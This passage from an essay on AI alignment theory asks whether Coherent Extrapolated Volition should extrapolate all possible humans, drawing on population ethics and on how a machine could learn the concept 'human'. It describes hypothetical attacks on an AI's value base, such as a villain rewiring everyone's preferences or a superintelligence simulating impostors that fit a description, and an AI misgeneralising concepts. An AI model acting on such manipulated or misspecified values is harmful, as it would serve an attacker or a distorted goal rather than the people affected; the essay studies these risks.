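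But this protection depends on the person's own standards. Yudkowsky compared extrapolation to climbing a mountain from the foothills of one's current self, and argued that a wiser self can't reach down and lift the process up. Dr. Evil could exploit this by changing people's current selves. Suppose his book leaves every factual belief intact, but makes readers love him and want to go on loving him however much they learn. They would know exactly what he had done and be grateful for it. If only half the population had read the book, the other half might change the readers' minds as they grew up together, but if everyone had read it, nobody in the base would start without that love for him.

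One commenter, arguing for a smaller base, compared relying on extrapolation to putting a dirty nappy in the washing machine and looking for a really good detergent, and proposed leaving the worst inputs out. A base of all possible humans includes those inputs, but it also includes people who never read the book and could argue with those who did.

It is also hard to tell correction from manipulation. The LessWrong post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* raises the concern that becoming smarter and better informed gradually changes what we value. Extrapolation might then give people new mental tools, designed to bring them into balance with others who have the same tools, and so replace the values it was meant to find. If this is right, extrapolation could remove the effects of Dr. Evil's book along with much else that people cared about. Including all possible humans wouldn't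 help, because they would go through the same process.

Manipulation is most dangerous when it reaches nearly everyone and changes the standards by which they would judge it. Ordinary culture might do the same without anyone planning it. A living population could share an assumption so basic that no amount of reflection would lead them to question it, while people from a culture that never arose would have found it strange.

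### Mistakes that everyone alive shares

In the discussion of the copying story, one participant described people as flawed calculators, each flawed in its own way. Examining many of them might give a better picture of correct calculation than examining only yourself. The participant offered this as a reason to extrapolate everyone even if you care only about acting on your own values, since other people's minds may help you find out what those values require. The same argument suggests a reason, unrelated to fraud, to widen the base.

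The participant was comparing one person with humanity, but the argument also applies to comparing humanity with the wider set of possible humans. Suppose a moral question has a correct answer, and each person's judgement is that answer plus an error shared across their culture and an error of their own. Averaging over 8 billion people from the same culture nearly eliminates the individual errors but doesn't reduce the shared one. Averaging over 100 cultures with unrelated errors of similar size would typically reduce the shared error to about a tenth of its size, because the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of independent sources.

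Living people come from different cultures, so they already provide some of this benefit. Possible humans would add to it only if their mistakes were fairly independent, and they would still share any mistake built into human nature. The calculation also assumes that there is a correct moral answer for CEV to measure. Yudkowsky thought it quite unlikely that there was a grand unifying moral theory to discover, and expected people to settle the question by making decisions. If there is no correct answer, the differences between cultures are not measurement errors, and averaging over more cultures has no obvious advantage.

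Yudkowsky was also relaxed about accidents affecting the outcome. He wrote that the fate of humankind might depend on a bird chirping outside the programmers' window, or on a science fiction novel, and he credited Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* with starting him on this line of thought. If small causes have large effects whatever we do, a base that depends on who happens to be alive is just one more accident. But Dr. Evil, unlike a bird, has a stake in the result, and Yudkowsky did want to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the initial dynamic. A base of living people gives them a motive to multiply their supporters and kill their opponents. Including all possible humans removes that motive, though people could still fight over the definition and the weights.

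### Yudkowsky's imaginary populations

Yudkowsky suggested two fallbacks in case humanity stays selfish after extrapolation, the generic human and the imaginary civilisation of nice people. Both also start from people who don't exist. He added that the programmers might give the generic human an initial push towards altruism, or towards transpersonal philosophy, which looks beyond the individual self.

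These fallbacks show that Yudkowsky didn't think the method had to start from real people. They would also defeat the copying attack, because nothing Dr. Evil did to the living population would change an imaginary one. But they include different people from an all-possible base. The generic human is a single mind, so there would be no disagreements to settle and no shares to assign, but also no diversity. The imaginary civilisation is diverse, but its members are chosen for being nice. An all-possible base would also include cruel people, so it would help less with the problem that led Yudkowsky to consider imaginary people.

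Another difference is that programmers would turn to the fallbacks after seeing that extrapolating the living had gone badly, whereas the 2010 proposal was for the first attempt. This matters because Yudkowsky warned against changing the starting population until the result pleases the programmers, which he called gerrymandering. He would also tell the al-Qaeda programmers in his thought experiment not to keep trying until extrapolated humanity turns out Muslim.

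He measured the danger in bits of influence over the future. Choosing between two options takes one bit, and each doubling of the options adds another, so the three attempts he would allow amount to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, and sixteen would amount to four. He thought a first failure should make the programmers rethink their whole strategy before trying again, but that continuing despite accusations of gerrymandering might be better than letting humanity perish.

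He did accept some kinds of search. If the first method of extrapolation found no agreement, the machine could try a few others that were also plausible ways to find out what humanity wants. For example, it could vary how far it extrapolated people and try two orders of calculation. The machine would look only for coherence, stop at a satisfactory result, and not force agreement where none existed. A Last Judge would check the answer.

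An all-possible base would give its designers many more choices than that. Even 20 yes-or-no decisions about who is human and how much each kind should count would produce 2²⁰ possible bases, a little over a million. Choosing freely among them would give the designers 20 bits of influence. They could pick whichever base suited them best if they saw the results first, but settling all 20 decisions beforehand would not be gerrymandering in Yudkowsky's sense.

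## Whether people who never exist have a claim to be heard

The commenters who proposed an all-possible base in 2010 wanted to stop anyone from rigging CEV by changing the living population. Other people might support the same base for different reasons, and it helps to separate three of them:

- We owe merely possible humans a say. On this view, leaving out the sister Szilard never had is unfair to her, just as leaving out a living woman would be.
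- Their views are evidence about what is good. People from cultures that never arose might spot a mistake that everyone alive makes.
- Including them guards against manipulation, as the 2010 commenters hoped.

Merely possible humans must have moral claims if we include them because we owe them a say, but other reasons for including them don't require this. A novelist can learn something by working out what an invented character would think of a plan, without owing the character anything. Programmers could likewise consult models of possible people because the models are informative, or because a fixed extrapolation base is hard to manipulate.

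Which possible people the programmers should include depends on why they include any. If they want evidence, they need only a good sample, and they can leave out people with terrible judgement. Once they have modelled one possible person, modelling another who would hold the same opinions for the same reasons adds almost nothing. But if we owe possible people a say, each of the two has a full claim, and bad judgement doesn't cancel it, just as it doesn't take away a living citizen's vote.

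### Complaints from people who never exist

Most people doubt that those who never exist have any claim to be heard. Roberts and Wasserman, in *Harming Future Persons*, observe that few of us think we can wrong people by never bringing them into existence, although we clearly must meet strict standards in how we treat people who will exist. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, imagines a button that would create Eve, who would live 60 happy years without making anyone else worse off. If nobody presses it, Eve will not exist to object, and Pummer denies that there can be "ghostly" complaints on her behalf.

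This argument applies only to merely possible humans. A girl born a century after CEV starts will exist, so she will be able to complain about the world the machine has shaped.

Merely possible people can matter to a decision. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a woman who knows that any child she has will be so ill that he lives only a few years, in pain that nobody can fully relieve. It would be wrong to conceive him, mostly because of what his life would be like. If she decides against it, her reason is the suffering he would have had, even though he never exists. Many people also think that a couple who could have a happy child have no moral reason to do so. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the Asymmetry. If it is right, the interests of merely possible people can count against creating them but never in favour of it, which gives little support to the idea that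 they should have votes.

The Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson argued that we have no moral reason to create people just because they would be happy. As Parfit reports it, Narveson holds that happiness is good because it is good for people. On this view, we benefit existing people by making them happy, but causing someone to exist does not benefit that person, so creating happy people benefits nobody and is morally neutral.

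Parfit begins his reply with a community that buries nuclear waste to live slightly better for a century. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation, and thousands of people contract a disease that kills them at about 40. By then, the choice of energy policy has changed who married whom and when they conceived children, so none of the victims would have existed under the safer policy. Their lives are worth living, so the policy was not worse for any of them. Parfit thinks the policy still plainly had a bad effect, which means that something can be bad without being worse for anyone.

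He also found a contradiction in a principle close to Narveson's, which judges each outcome by whether it is worse for, or bad for, the people who exist in it. Suppose that in one outcome Jack has a dreadful life and Jill never exists, while in the other Jill has a dreadful life and Jack never exists. The outcome with Jack is worse because it is bad for Jack and does Jill no good. By the same reasoning, the outcome with Jill is worse, so each outcome would have to be worse than the other.

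Parfit proposes that, when the same number of people would live either way, it is bad if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. This principle uses merely possible people as a standard of comparison. We compare the victims of the radiation with the healthier people who would have lived under the safer policy, but we don't have to ask the healthier people what they want. Parfit also defends the belief that causing someone to exist can be good for that person, but he avoids saying that never existing would have been worse for them. So Szilard's sister has no loss to complain of, even under a theory unusually favorable to possible people.

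### Judging a choice by the people it creates

A simple way to include future humans and exclude merely possible ones is to consider everyone who ever actually lives. In *Voices from another world*, Hare (2007) criticises this approach, which he calls moral actualism.

Our choices partly determine who is actual, which is a problem for the view that only actual people count. In *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*, Spencer considers a case where we can create a person called Misery, whose life would be miserable, or create nobody. If we create her, she is actual and our choice was bad for her, so we should not have made it. If we don't create her, she is not actual and her suffering doesn't count, so we were permitted to create her, but would have lost that permission by doing so.

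The theory does no better when the choice is between creating Misery and creating Moremisery, whose life would be even worse. Only the woman we create counts, so whichever one we create, we ought to have created the other. If we create Misery, the theory implies that we should have created Moremisery, which Spencer thinks is clearly false.

Hare concludes that what would have happened to the person in your position sometimes matters, even if that person never exists. Parfit's example of a 14-year-old girl who wants a baby shows how this could work. If she waits, she will have a different child, but whoever fills the role of "her child" will have a better start. For CEV, the role might be "the citizens of the next century".

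Parfit had objected to this kind of reasoning because "her child" could refer to several different children. Saying that waiting would be better for her child therefore doesn't describe a benefit to any particular person, and relies on a new principle that needs its own justification. Hare may be able to supply one, but it would require us to care how well the role is filled. It wouldn't follow that everyone who might have filled it has a claim to vote.

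Spencer keeps actualism but adds that if an act would be wrong if we did it, it is wrong even if we don't. This rules out creating Misery but leaves us free not to create Joy, who would be happy. On Spencer's view, we are obliged to create Joy only if we do create her, so nobody can break the obligation.

In *What is Moral Actualism*, Bax answers Hare differently, arguing that "actual" should mean existing now. This fits Yudkowsky's starting base, but it excludes both the girl born a century later and Szilard's sister. Anyone who thinks the girl has a claim and the sister doesn't will need a different argument.

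### Agreement behind a veil of ignorance

In *A Theory of Justice*, the philosopher John Rawls (1999) asks which principles people would agree on in the "original position", where a veil of ignorance hides from them their class, talents, values and generation. Someone who doesn't know whether she is rich or poor can't choose principles to suit herself. If the veil also hid whether she ever exists, this test of fairness might seem to favour merely possible people.

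Rawls rejects this. He considers three groups of participants (living people, everyone who lives at some time, and all possible people) and chooses the living. He argues that an assembly of all actual or possible people would stop being a natural guide to intuition and "would lack a clear sense". He wants a viewpoint that anyone can take up at any time, just by reasoning within certain limits.

Rawls's participants know that they are contemporaries, so they could agree to save nothing for later generations. Rawls prevents this by changing what they care about and adding a constraint on the principles they can choose, but later generations still don't take part. Grey argues in *Possible Persons* that contract theories offer limited help even with future people, because contracts hold between contemporaries.

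Rawls's objection has less force against CEV, because a machine doesn't need a viewpoint that a person could adopt just by thinking. CEV is also more sensitive to how many people are included. Rawls's participants don't know what distinguishes them from one another, so they all reason alike, and he can treat their agreement as the decision of one person picked at random. Adding a trillion possible people wouldn't affect that agreement, but it could completely change the result of CEV, where people keep their own wishes.

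Parfit explains why the assembly is hard to make sense of. Suppose the participants have to choose a principle that affects how many people will live. If they assume that they will exist whatever they choose, they are biased, like people who assume they will be men when choosing a principle that would disadvantage women. He illustrates the bias with two hells. In one, ten people suffer agony for fifty years, and in the other, ten million suffer equally for fifty years minus a day. Someone certain to be in one of them should prefer the second because it is a day shorter, though it contains almost a million times as much suffering.

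Some writers would remove the bias by having the participants suppose they might never exist. Parfit replies that we can imagine a history in which we never existed, but we can't suppose we never exist in actual history, so we can't ask what it would be rational to choose on that assumption. He concludes that this method can't settle how many people there should be.

A machine running CEV would face a similar problem. To find out what Szilard's sister would want, it would model her as existing, so she would answer as someone with a life to protect. There may well be a fact about what she would want if she existed, but people who want to include her in CEV still have to explain why that fact should influence a world in which she never exists.

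### Who belongs to the electorate

Democratic theorists have a version of this dispute called the boundary problem, the question of who makes up "the people". In 1970, the political scientist Robert Dahl complained that the great philosophers of democracy had almost totally neglected it. Frederick Whelan argued in 1983 that democracy can't solve it, because a vote on who may vote already needs voters. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation*, Tännsjö follows Gustaf Arrhenius in answering that a theory can still state an ideal, and that we can judge real electorates by how close they come to it, however they arose.

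The all-affected principle is a popular ideal which holds that anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, attribute its appeal to its simplicity. Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that the principle is circular, because whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, and that depends on who is allowed to vote. He preferred to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which would mean almost everybody on almost every question. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, hold that any complete version of the principle must choose between actual, probable and possible effects.

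People whom a decision might affect differ from merely possible people. A farmer who lives below a proposed dam exists whether or not anyone builds it. Under Goodin's argument, he gets a vote before we know whether the dam will be built. Giving a vote to a child who would be born only if the dam went ahead requires a further argument.

Tännsjö considers that step and sorts future people by how their existence depends on the decision. "Necessary" people will exist whatever is decided, "actual" people will exist because of the decision that was made, and "merely possible" people would have existed if the decision had been different. Like Parfit, he thinks that a few generations after a major political decision, almost no one will be a necessary person. Actual future people owe their existence to the decision, so it has not made them worse off than they would have been. Tännsjö also finds it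 hard to believe that we affect merely possible people by not bringing them into existence. He concludes that neither actual nor merely possible future people need a vote under the all-affected principle.

He still thinks it could be wrong to neglect the future, for example by storing nuclear waste badly, even though doing so wrongs nobody in particular.

His argument therefore excludes future humans as well as merely possible ones. There are two good replies in the case of future humans, though neither helps a merely possible person like Szilard's sister. The first is that being worse off than you would have been is a narrow test. A girl born a century after CEV starts has to live under the machine's decisions, even if she owes her life to them, and that might entitle her to a say. The second is that CEV would keep making decisions. Once the girl is alive, she is a necessary person in relation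 to the next decision, and it can affect her in the ordinary sense. A procedure like Moret's, which adds new beings as they come into existence, would count her wishes then.

### When the decision settles who exists

Suppose the programmers want to count future humans from the start but leave out merely possible ones. The machine then has to identify who will exist before it can work out what they want. This is circular, because who will exist depends on what the machine does, which in turn depends on what those people want.

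A choice that Tännsjö describes shows what goes wrong. Under policy A, ten billion people will live very happy lives. Under policy B, eleven billion different people will live lives barely worth living. Each rule for representing them gives a different answer:

| People represented | Result |
|---|---|
| Those who will exist under the chosen policy | Either policy wins, because the people it creates are glad of it |
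| All who could exist under either policy, with one vote each | B wins by eleven billion to ten billion |
| All who could exist under either policy, with votes in proportion to what they stand to gain | A wins, but a barely happy population would win if it were large enough |

If only people who will exist count, the machine can justify whatever it does by creating people who approve. A plan that would create people like Misery has the opposite problem, because carrying it out would create people who object to it.

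Weighting votes by what each person stands to gain avoids both difficulties, and in this case it gives the answer most people would want. But suppose a very happy life is worth 100 units and a barely happy one is worth 1. Policy A then gets 1,000 billion votes, so B would win if it created more than 1,000 billion barely happy people. This is what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose members all live extremely well. Tännsjö accepts it, but he knows many people don't.

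The circle appears only when membership depends on the outcome. A base of existing humans is fixed when the machine starts, and a base of all possible humans is fixed before that. Adding only future humans requires the machine to predict its own decision before it can reach one, even though this option looks like a natural compromise between the other two. Letting people in as they are born avoids this problem, but it leaves those already included to decide who comes next.

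### A vote to be created

Including all possible humans in the base avoids the circularity but gives the possible ones an interest in being created. Suppose the 8 billion living people and 792 billion possible people from earlier have equal votes, there are 800 billion units of resources, and a life is just worth living on one unit. If the machine creates nobody, each living person gets 100 units, and if it creates all the possible people, everyone gets one. If all the possible people prefer a life just worth living to no life, they will vote for creation and outvote the living by 99% to 1%.

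Suppose instead that the machine could create only a tenth of them. They would disagree about who should be created, but they could still agree that as many as possible should be. CEV acts on agreement, so this shared wish might survive when their more specific wishes cancel out.

One way to resist the result is to deny that all possible humans would vote this way. Some might come to accept antinatalism, which *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts 2025) describes as the view that human extinction would be better than survival even if the additional people would have been happy. Others might be generous enough to put the living first, as living people sometimes put strangers first. But relying on the generosity of people whose existence is at stake would be risky.

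Another reply is that the vote serves a wish that nobody has. Spencer notes that an actual person can prefer a world in which she never exists, even though she would have no preferences in that world. The same reasoning applies in reverse to Joy. She may be glad to exist if we create her, but if we don't, nobody is disappointed, even though there is still a fact about what she would have preferred.

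Many possible humans could not be created. For example, no plan available to a machine today could bring Szilard's sister into existence. The LessWrong post *Mistakes with nonexistent people* argues that people who won't exist under any of our choices don't matter. On that view, even someone who cares about the interests of people we could create need not give the sister a vote.

The programmers could also discard each possible person's wish to exist, much as Yudkowsky deleted Dennis's own name from his advice about who should own the world. Possible humans would then vote only on how the people who do exist should live. The wish would be hard to remove completely, because a possible person who wants to exist could still vote for a larger population or for the culture that would have produced her. If we include possible humans as evidence, or to prevent manipulation, losing a self-interested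 vote matters little. But if we include them because we owe them a say, we would be ignoring them on the question that matters most to them.

Tännsjö thinks that decisions about the future require what he calls the epistemic model of democracy, which treats voting as a way of finding the right answer, rather than the aggregation model, which treats it as a way of adding up interests. He thinks the present generation should look for the morally correct policy without pretending to represent people who may never live.

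The epistemic model relies on Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and voters make their mistakes independently, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right than that of a smaller one. If each voter has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, a majority of three is right about 35% of the time, and adding voters lowers that further. Possible humans could therefore improve the machine's judgement even if they have no claim to be heard, but only if they tend to be right about what is good.

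## Why it is easier to point at humans than to describe them

Before a machine can consult possible humans, it has to know which possible minds are human. Wei Dai, who wrote the story about Dr. Evil's trillion copies, raised this problem in 2010. He wrote that the programmers would need a definition of "human" that could pick out "all human minds from the space of all possible minds", as well as tell existing humans from existing non-humans.

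If the base includes only existing humans, the programmers can avoid most of the difficulty of defining "human" by pointing. They give the machine a clue that leads it to existing humans, and it can then inspect them. The machine can't inspect merely possible humans, so the description alone has to determine which possible minds count as human.

### Featherless bipeds

The ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius writes that Plato won applause for defining man as a featherless animal with two feet. Diogenes the Cynic then plucked a fowl, brought it into the lecture room and announced that it was Plato's man. The definition soon gained the words "having broad nails", according to the translation in The Art and Popular Culture Encyclopedia's *Featherless biped*.

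Yudkowsky retells the story in *Similarity Clusters* (2008) to show that a poor definition can still be a good clue. If there is no plucked chicken nearby, someone told to look for featherless bipeds will find people and ignore the houses, vases and sandwiches. Once they have found a few people, they can see what else people share, such as language, red blood and vulnerability to hemlock. They then know enough to see that Diogenes' plucked chicken doesn't belong. Using the clue also doesn't exclude people who don't fit it, such as the amputees one reader mentioned, because we recognise them as human without counting their legs.

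Yudkowsky thought that the right set of gene sequences could single out all humans and nothing else, "at least for now". This works because the creatures that were intermediate between us and chimpanzees, our closest living relatives, are extinct. Nearly everyone with human DNA also has human parents, a human body and human emotions, so a test for any one of these produces almost the same list of 8 billion people. The programmers' definition of "human" could even differ a little from the machine's, and both would still include everyone on the list.

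### The minds in between

The space of possible minds has no gap between humans and nonhumans. Starting from the sister Szilard never had, we can imagine a woman just like her who feels slightly less pity, then another who feels even less, or who cares a little more about arranging pebbles. Enough small changes lead to a chimpanzee, a chess program or a creature that wants only correctly sorted heaps of pebbles. Every mind along the way is possible, and no step is an obvious boundary between human and nonhuman.

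Features that occur together in living humans could also occur separately in other possible minds. One possible mind has human DNA but no emotion that we would recognise, while another has all our emotions but runs on a computer and never had parents. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), the researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for the breakdown of the concepts behind a goal. His example from physics is the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light until physicists abandoned the idea. The concept "human" would splinter in the same way, because tests that agree about everyone alive would disagree about these possible minds.

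A LessWrong commenter showed how this could defeat even a very detailed clue. The commenter imagines telling an AI whose wishes to follow by giving it a DNA sequence, rough brain scans and recordings of daily life. Only one living person fits this description. But the AI later meets a superintelligence that loves sorted pebbles and simulates vast numbers of beings who also fit the description and who, after extrapolation, desperately want the pebbles sorted. The AI then helps sort them. With an all-possible base, nobody would need to simulate these impostors, because a loose definition would admit them merely for being possible.

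### What billions of examples leave open

The programmers might skip the definition and let the machine learn what a human is from billions of examples. In machine learning, a concept is a rule that includes some things and excludes others. *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* uses the concept of a good day for tennis to show how many such rules there are. A day can be sunny, cloudy or rainy, and warm or cold, with normal or high humidity and strong or weak wind, which makes 24 kinds of day. A concept can include or exclude each kind, so there are 2²⁴ possible concepts, or about 16.8 million.

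Labelling one kind of day as good or bad rules out half of the remaining concepts. After ten labels, 16,384 (2¹⁴) concepts still fit, and exactly half of these include any given unlabelled kind of day. Likewise, eight billion examples rule out an enormous number of concepts of "human", but for any mind outside the examples, as many of the remaining concepts include it as exclude it.

A learner therefore needs an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some rules over others. Yudkowsky stresses in *Magical Categories* that this bias determines which of the concepts that fit the data the learner chooses, and that it may not choose the one its teacher had in mind. A preference for simple rules helps, but it doesn't always identify the intended concept. In an example from Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, a teacher accepts 3, 5, 13 and 19 and rejects 4, 14 and 28. The concept could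 be all odd numbers, the odd numbers from 3 to 19, the primes from 3 to 19, or just the four accepted numbers. Only the first two of these rules include 9.

A base of existing humans is like the bare list of four numbers. Anyone who wants to go beyond the list has to choose among the other rules, and the rejected numbers don't help decide whether 9 belongs, because they are all even. Our examples of non-humans, such as chimpanzees, octopuses and tables, are similarly remote, so a learner can infer very little from them about a mind that differs from ours only in its capacity for pity.

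Some researchers have therefore tried to do without negative examples. *Learning a concept using only positive examples* imagines a tiny factory that assembles burritos atom by atom and must make them similar to those it has studied. The aim is to find a region that contains no edge cases, since those lie outside the domain of the examples. *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples* adds a distant gamma-ray burst that has made all the world's ingredients slightly more radioactive. Every burrito in the sample now shares this irrelevant feature, and the system learns it along with the rest. Living humans also share irrelevant features, such as being born after 1900. A learner that took this one to be essential would exclude Szilard's sister, who would have been born in 1898. Programmers could easily correct that mistake, but they would also have to notice all the others like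 it.

Sometimes the examples don't contain the answer in any form. Yudkowsky's case is Terri Schiavo, an American woman whose severe brain damage led to a long legal fight over keeping her alive. A machine that had learned the difference between living and dead people from pictures of ancient Greeks could not work out from them whether ending her life support would be murder. Nobody in ancient Greece kept breathing on life support after losing most of their brain, so whoever labelled the pictures never had to consider what matters in such a case. Similarly, someone can sort living people from chimpanzees without deciding how little pity a being can feel and still count as human, or whether a human must have been born.

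### How much depends on the edge

A simple calculation illustrates how many possible humans might be borderline. Suppose d numbers describe a mind, each measuring one feature, and a mind is human if it lies within a certain distance of a typical human. The human minds then fill the d-dimensional equivalent of a ball, whose volume is proportional to its radius to the power d. A ball with 99% of the radius therefore has 0.99^d of the volume, and the remaining 1 − 0.99^d lies in the outer 1% of the radius.

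| Features | Share of the volume in the outer 1% | Volume if the radius grows by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 1.03 times as large |
| 100 | 63% | 2.7 times as large |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | About 21,000 times as large |

If each part of the ball counts in proportion to its volume, then with 1,000 features nearly all possible humans are borderline cases. Moving the edge outward by 1% would also leave the humans inside the original edge with about one vote in 21,000.

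The calculation assumes that the features vary independently on comparable scales, and that every combination inside the ball is a possible human. Real human features depend on one another, which reduces the effective number of dimensions. The result doesn't depend on the ball's round shape, because shrinking any shape by 1% in every direction removes the same fraction of its volume. It does depend heavily on counting all the minds in the ball equally, and would change if minds near the centre were given more weight.

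A mind can also be near the edge without being strange. One that differs from the typical human by one unit on each of 1,000 features might seem quite ordinary, yet it is as far from the centre as one that differs by about 32 units on a single feature. The calculation therefore shows how much depends on the exact radius, but is weaker evidence of how odd the voters would be.

Leaving out unclear cases works better for a machine that guards a diamond than for one that counts votes. One LessWrong commenter defended the approach for the diamond. If someone takes the diamond apart molecule by molecule and puts it back together, the machine can treat the case as ambiguous and look for another plan, since it needs only one in which the diamond is clearly safe. A machine that counts votes has to include or exclude every mind. If humans are a ball in a space of 1,000 features, leaving out the outer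 1% of its radius would exclude almost everybody, and the smaller ball would still have borderline cases.

### "Human" as a natural category

The counting argument treats all rules alike, but features in the world don't occur in random combinations. Yudkowsky himself considers humans a natural class, because we share a brain architecture. A capable machine might discover this class with very little help, as a child learns the word "dog" from a few dogs.

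Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a mathematical reason to expect some agreement of this kind. They consider two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things but may explain them by different hidden variables. Alice's variable is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

- Once you know the variable, learning about one of the observables gives you no further information about the other.
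- You can work out the variable from either observable alone.

Temperature is their standard example. Two well-separated portions of a gas in equilibrium have the same temperature, so you can find it from either one. Once you know it, the detailed state of one portion gives you no information about the state of the other.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that Bob can always calculate Alice's natural latent from his own variable if his variable also accounts for everything linking the two observables. Bob's variable must then contain any information found in both observables, which includes Alice's latent. They also prove that only natural latents come with this guarantee, and that the results hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

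The human design looks like a fair candidate. You could learn most of it from any one healthy adult, and once you know it, examining one stranger tells you little more about another. An alien biologist who studied us would then probably arrive at a similar concept, and would know whom we meant if we pointed. But the theorem applies where both observers make the same predictions, and it doesn't determine how far a mind can depart from the human design and still be human. Two observers could agree on every prediction about a mind and still disagree about whether to call it human.

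That disagreement may be harmless until something important depends on the word. In an essay published on the same day as *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky describes an AI that learns to recognise paperclips from examples that include near misses such as staples. "Paperclip" is a fairly natural category for us because we can check whether an object holds papers together. But if the AI's goal is to fill the universe with paperclips, it might consider making them the size of molecules. Its programmers never considered this, and no experiment can show whether such objects are the paperclips they wanted.

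Yudkowsky calls a category unnatural when its boundary depends sensitively on the values of the person who draws it. He compares a poison that destroys one kidney with one that destroys most of the brain but leaves the body breathing. We call only the second fatal, because we care more about brains than kidneys. In the same way, "human" can be a natural category for a biologist but an unnatural one for the programmers of CEV. They have to decide whether a borderline mind should have a vote, and studying the mind more closely may not settle the question.

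### Concepts in today's neural networks

Some later readers think that modern AI has refuted *Magical Categories*. The essay mocked the hope that a machine could learn a concept like "smile" from examples, and warned that it might count tiny molecular smiley faces as smiles. One reader asked a language model about this case, and it answered correctly. Another replied that a model trained to give answers people rate highly would say the right thing whatever its goal. That objection matters less here, because the machine first needs to know what people would call human. But borderline humans would be a harder test than molecular smiley faces, since people readily agree about the smiley faces and the model may have already seen the example, which had been online for years.

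The experimental evidence is mixed on how closely networks share our concepts. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) found, across four experiments, that language models learned logical rules from examples much as people do, and matched human learning better than symbolic models with built-in logic did. This suggests that networks can acquire some of our inductive biases without anyone programming them in.

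Agreement is weaker for concepts that have no exact rule. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) compares how people and eight language models judged scenarios involving 15 emotions. The models reproduced the broad arrangement of the emotions, but they treated cases of the same emotion as more alike, and different emotions as more distinct, than people did. A learner with this tendency might draw a sharp line around "human" where people would hesitate.

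Trusting the consensus of several AI systems would not necessarily help. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) examines what 21 models associate with abstract concepts and finds that the models match people far less closely than people match one another. The three leading models compared in more detail were much closer to each other than to humans, so their agreement might only reflect a shared error.

Unfamiliar cases cause further trouble. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, found that pictures of cats, dogs and cars produced consistent patterns of activity inside two image-recognition networks. Pictures of rangoli, a South Asian decorative art that the networks had not learned to label, produced much less consistent patterns, and the networks assigned the pictures to many unrelated categories.

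Ponde and colleagues also tested two language models on sentences. The models clearly separated computer science from Shakespeare, with distances between the two groups at least 1.4 times those within a group. They barely separated hateful tweets from other tweets, a distinction that people dispute, with a ratio of 1.01. The study used only 100 examples of most categories and fairly small networks, so it is weak evidence about a superintelligence.

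*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on pointing and describing. It identifies 65 concepts that current models may be unable to put fully into words. Earlier studies measured human agreement on 37 of these and found moderate or strong agreement on about 28 (76%). People can evidently agree on instances of a concept even when a model cannot describe it fully. Many of the difficult concepts concern identity and social groups. The limits apply only to the kinds of model tested, and better models may overcome them.

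A superintelligence should be much better at predicting what people would call human. But where people have no settled opinion, the most accurate prediction is that they would disagree.

### Disputed cases among the living

Pointing at humans also has difficulties. *SIAI CV critique*, an early response to the 2004 proposal, objects that Yudkowsky never made clear how the machine would recognise human volition. Finding a person is easier than identifying what that person wants, which is a problem for any extrapolation base, however narrow. People also disagree about whether the narrow base should include embryos and patients who have lost most of their brain.

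These disputed cases are finite in number, and the programmers could investigate them one at a time. If there were 80 million of them alongside 8 billion undisputed people, admitting them all would give them just under 1% of the votes, so a mistake would rarely change the outcome. But Dr. Evil's trillion uploads would also be finite in number and actually exist, and whether they count as people would decide the result. Pointing therefore works well only while disputed cases are few, as they are now, and technology could change that.

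The programmers might also try to reach possible humans by pointing. They could start with living humans, extrapolate them, and ask which possible minds they would call human. In the paperclip case, Yudkowsky warned against treating this as a simple test, because the machine would still need to recognize what counts as asking and what counts as saying yes. Even if it could, living humans would have their reasons to keep others out, and if Dr. Evil had already rewired them, his book would shape their idea of a human being.

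## Definitions of "human" tested on hard cases

Programmers who wanted to include possible humans would need a rule that a machine could apply to a mind nobody has met. Here are five candidates, stated precisely enough to try out:

- Genome: a being is human if its DNA differs from a reference human genome at no more than 0.5% of the letters that line up.
- Descent: everyone alive 10,000 years ago was human, and so is any child of two humans.
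- Organisation: a being is human if its mind has the structure, drives and emotions that healthy adults share, whatever the mind runs on.
- Resemblance: a being is human if it is similar enough to at least one person on a fixed list of known humans.
- Reflection: a being is human if existing humans would agree to call it human once they knew more and had thought for longer.

The 0.5% and the 10,000 years are arbitrary, but rules of these kinds need some such figure.

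The table applies each rule to seven cases. The uploaded human is an adult whose scanned brain runs as software. The edited person is an otherwise ordinary woman whose parents had her genes altered so that she feels no empathy. The intermediate is an imaginary child with one human and one chimpanzee parent. Engineers built the artificial mind from scratch, and it cares about everything people care about. Nobody has run the extrapolation that the reflection rule requires, so the last column contains guesses.

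| Case | Genome | Descent | Organisation | Resemblance | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month-old infant | Yes | Yes | Not yet | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Person with severe dementia | Yes | Yes | No longer | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Neanderthal | Yes | No | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Uploaded human | No | No | Yes | Yes, if bodies don't count | Unclear |
| Person edited to lack empathy | Yes | Yes | Not if empathy is essential | Yes | Probably |
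| Human–chimpanzee child | Narrowly no | No | Unclear | Depends on the cut-off | Unclear |
| Artificial mind with human values | No | No | Depends how it works | Depends what we compare | Unclear |

The two biological rules correctly include the infant and the dementia patient but exclude the upload, even if she remembers her childhood and wants what she always wanted. The organisation rule includes her but excludes the infant.

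### DNA

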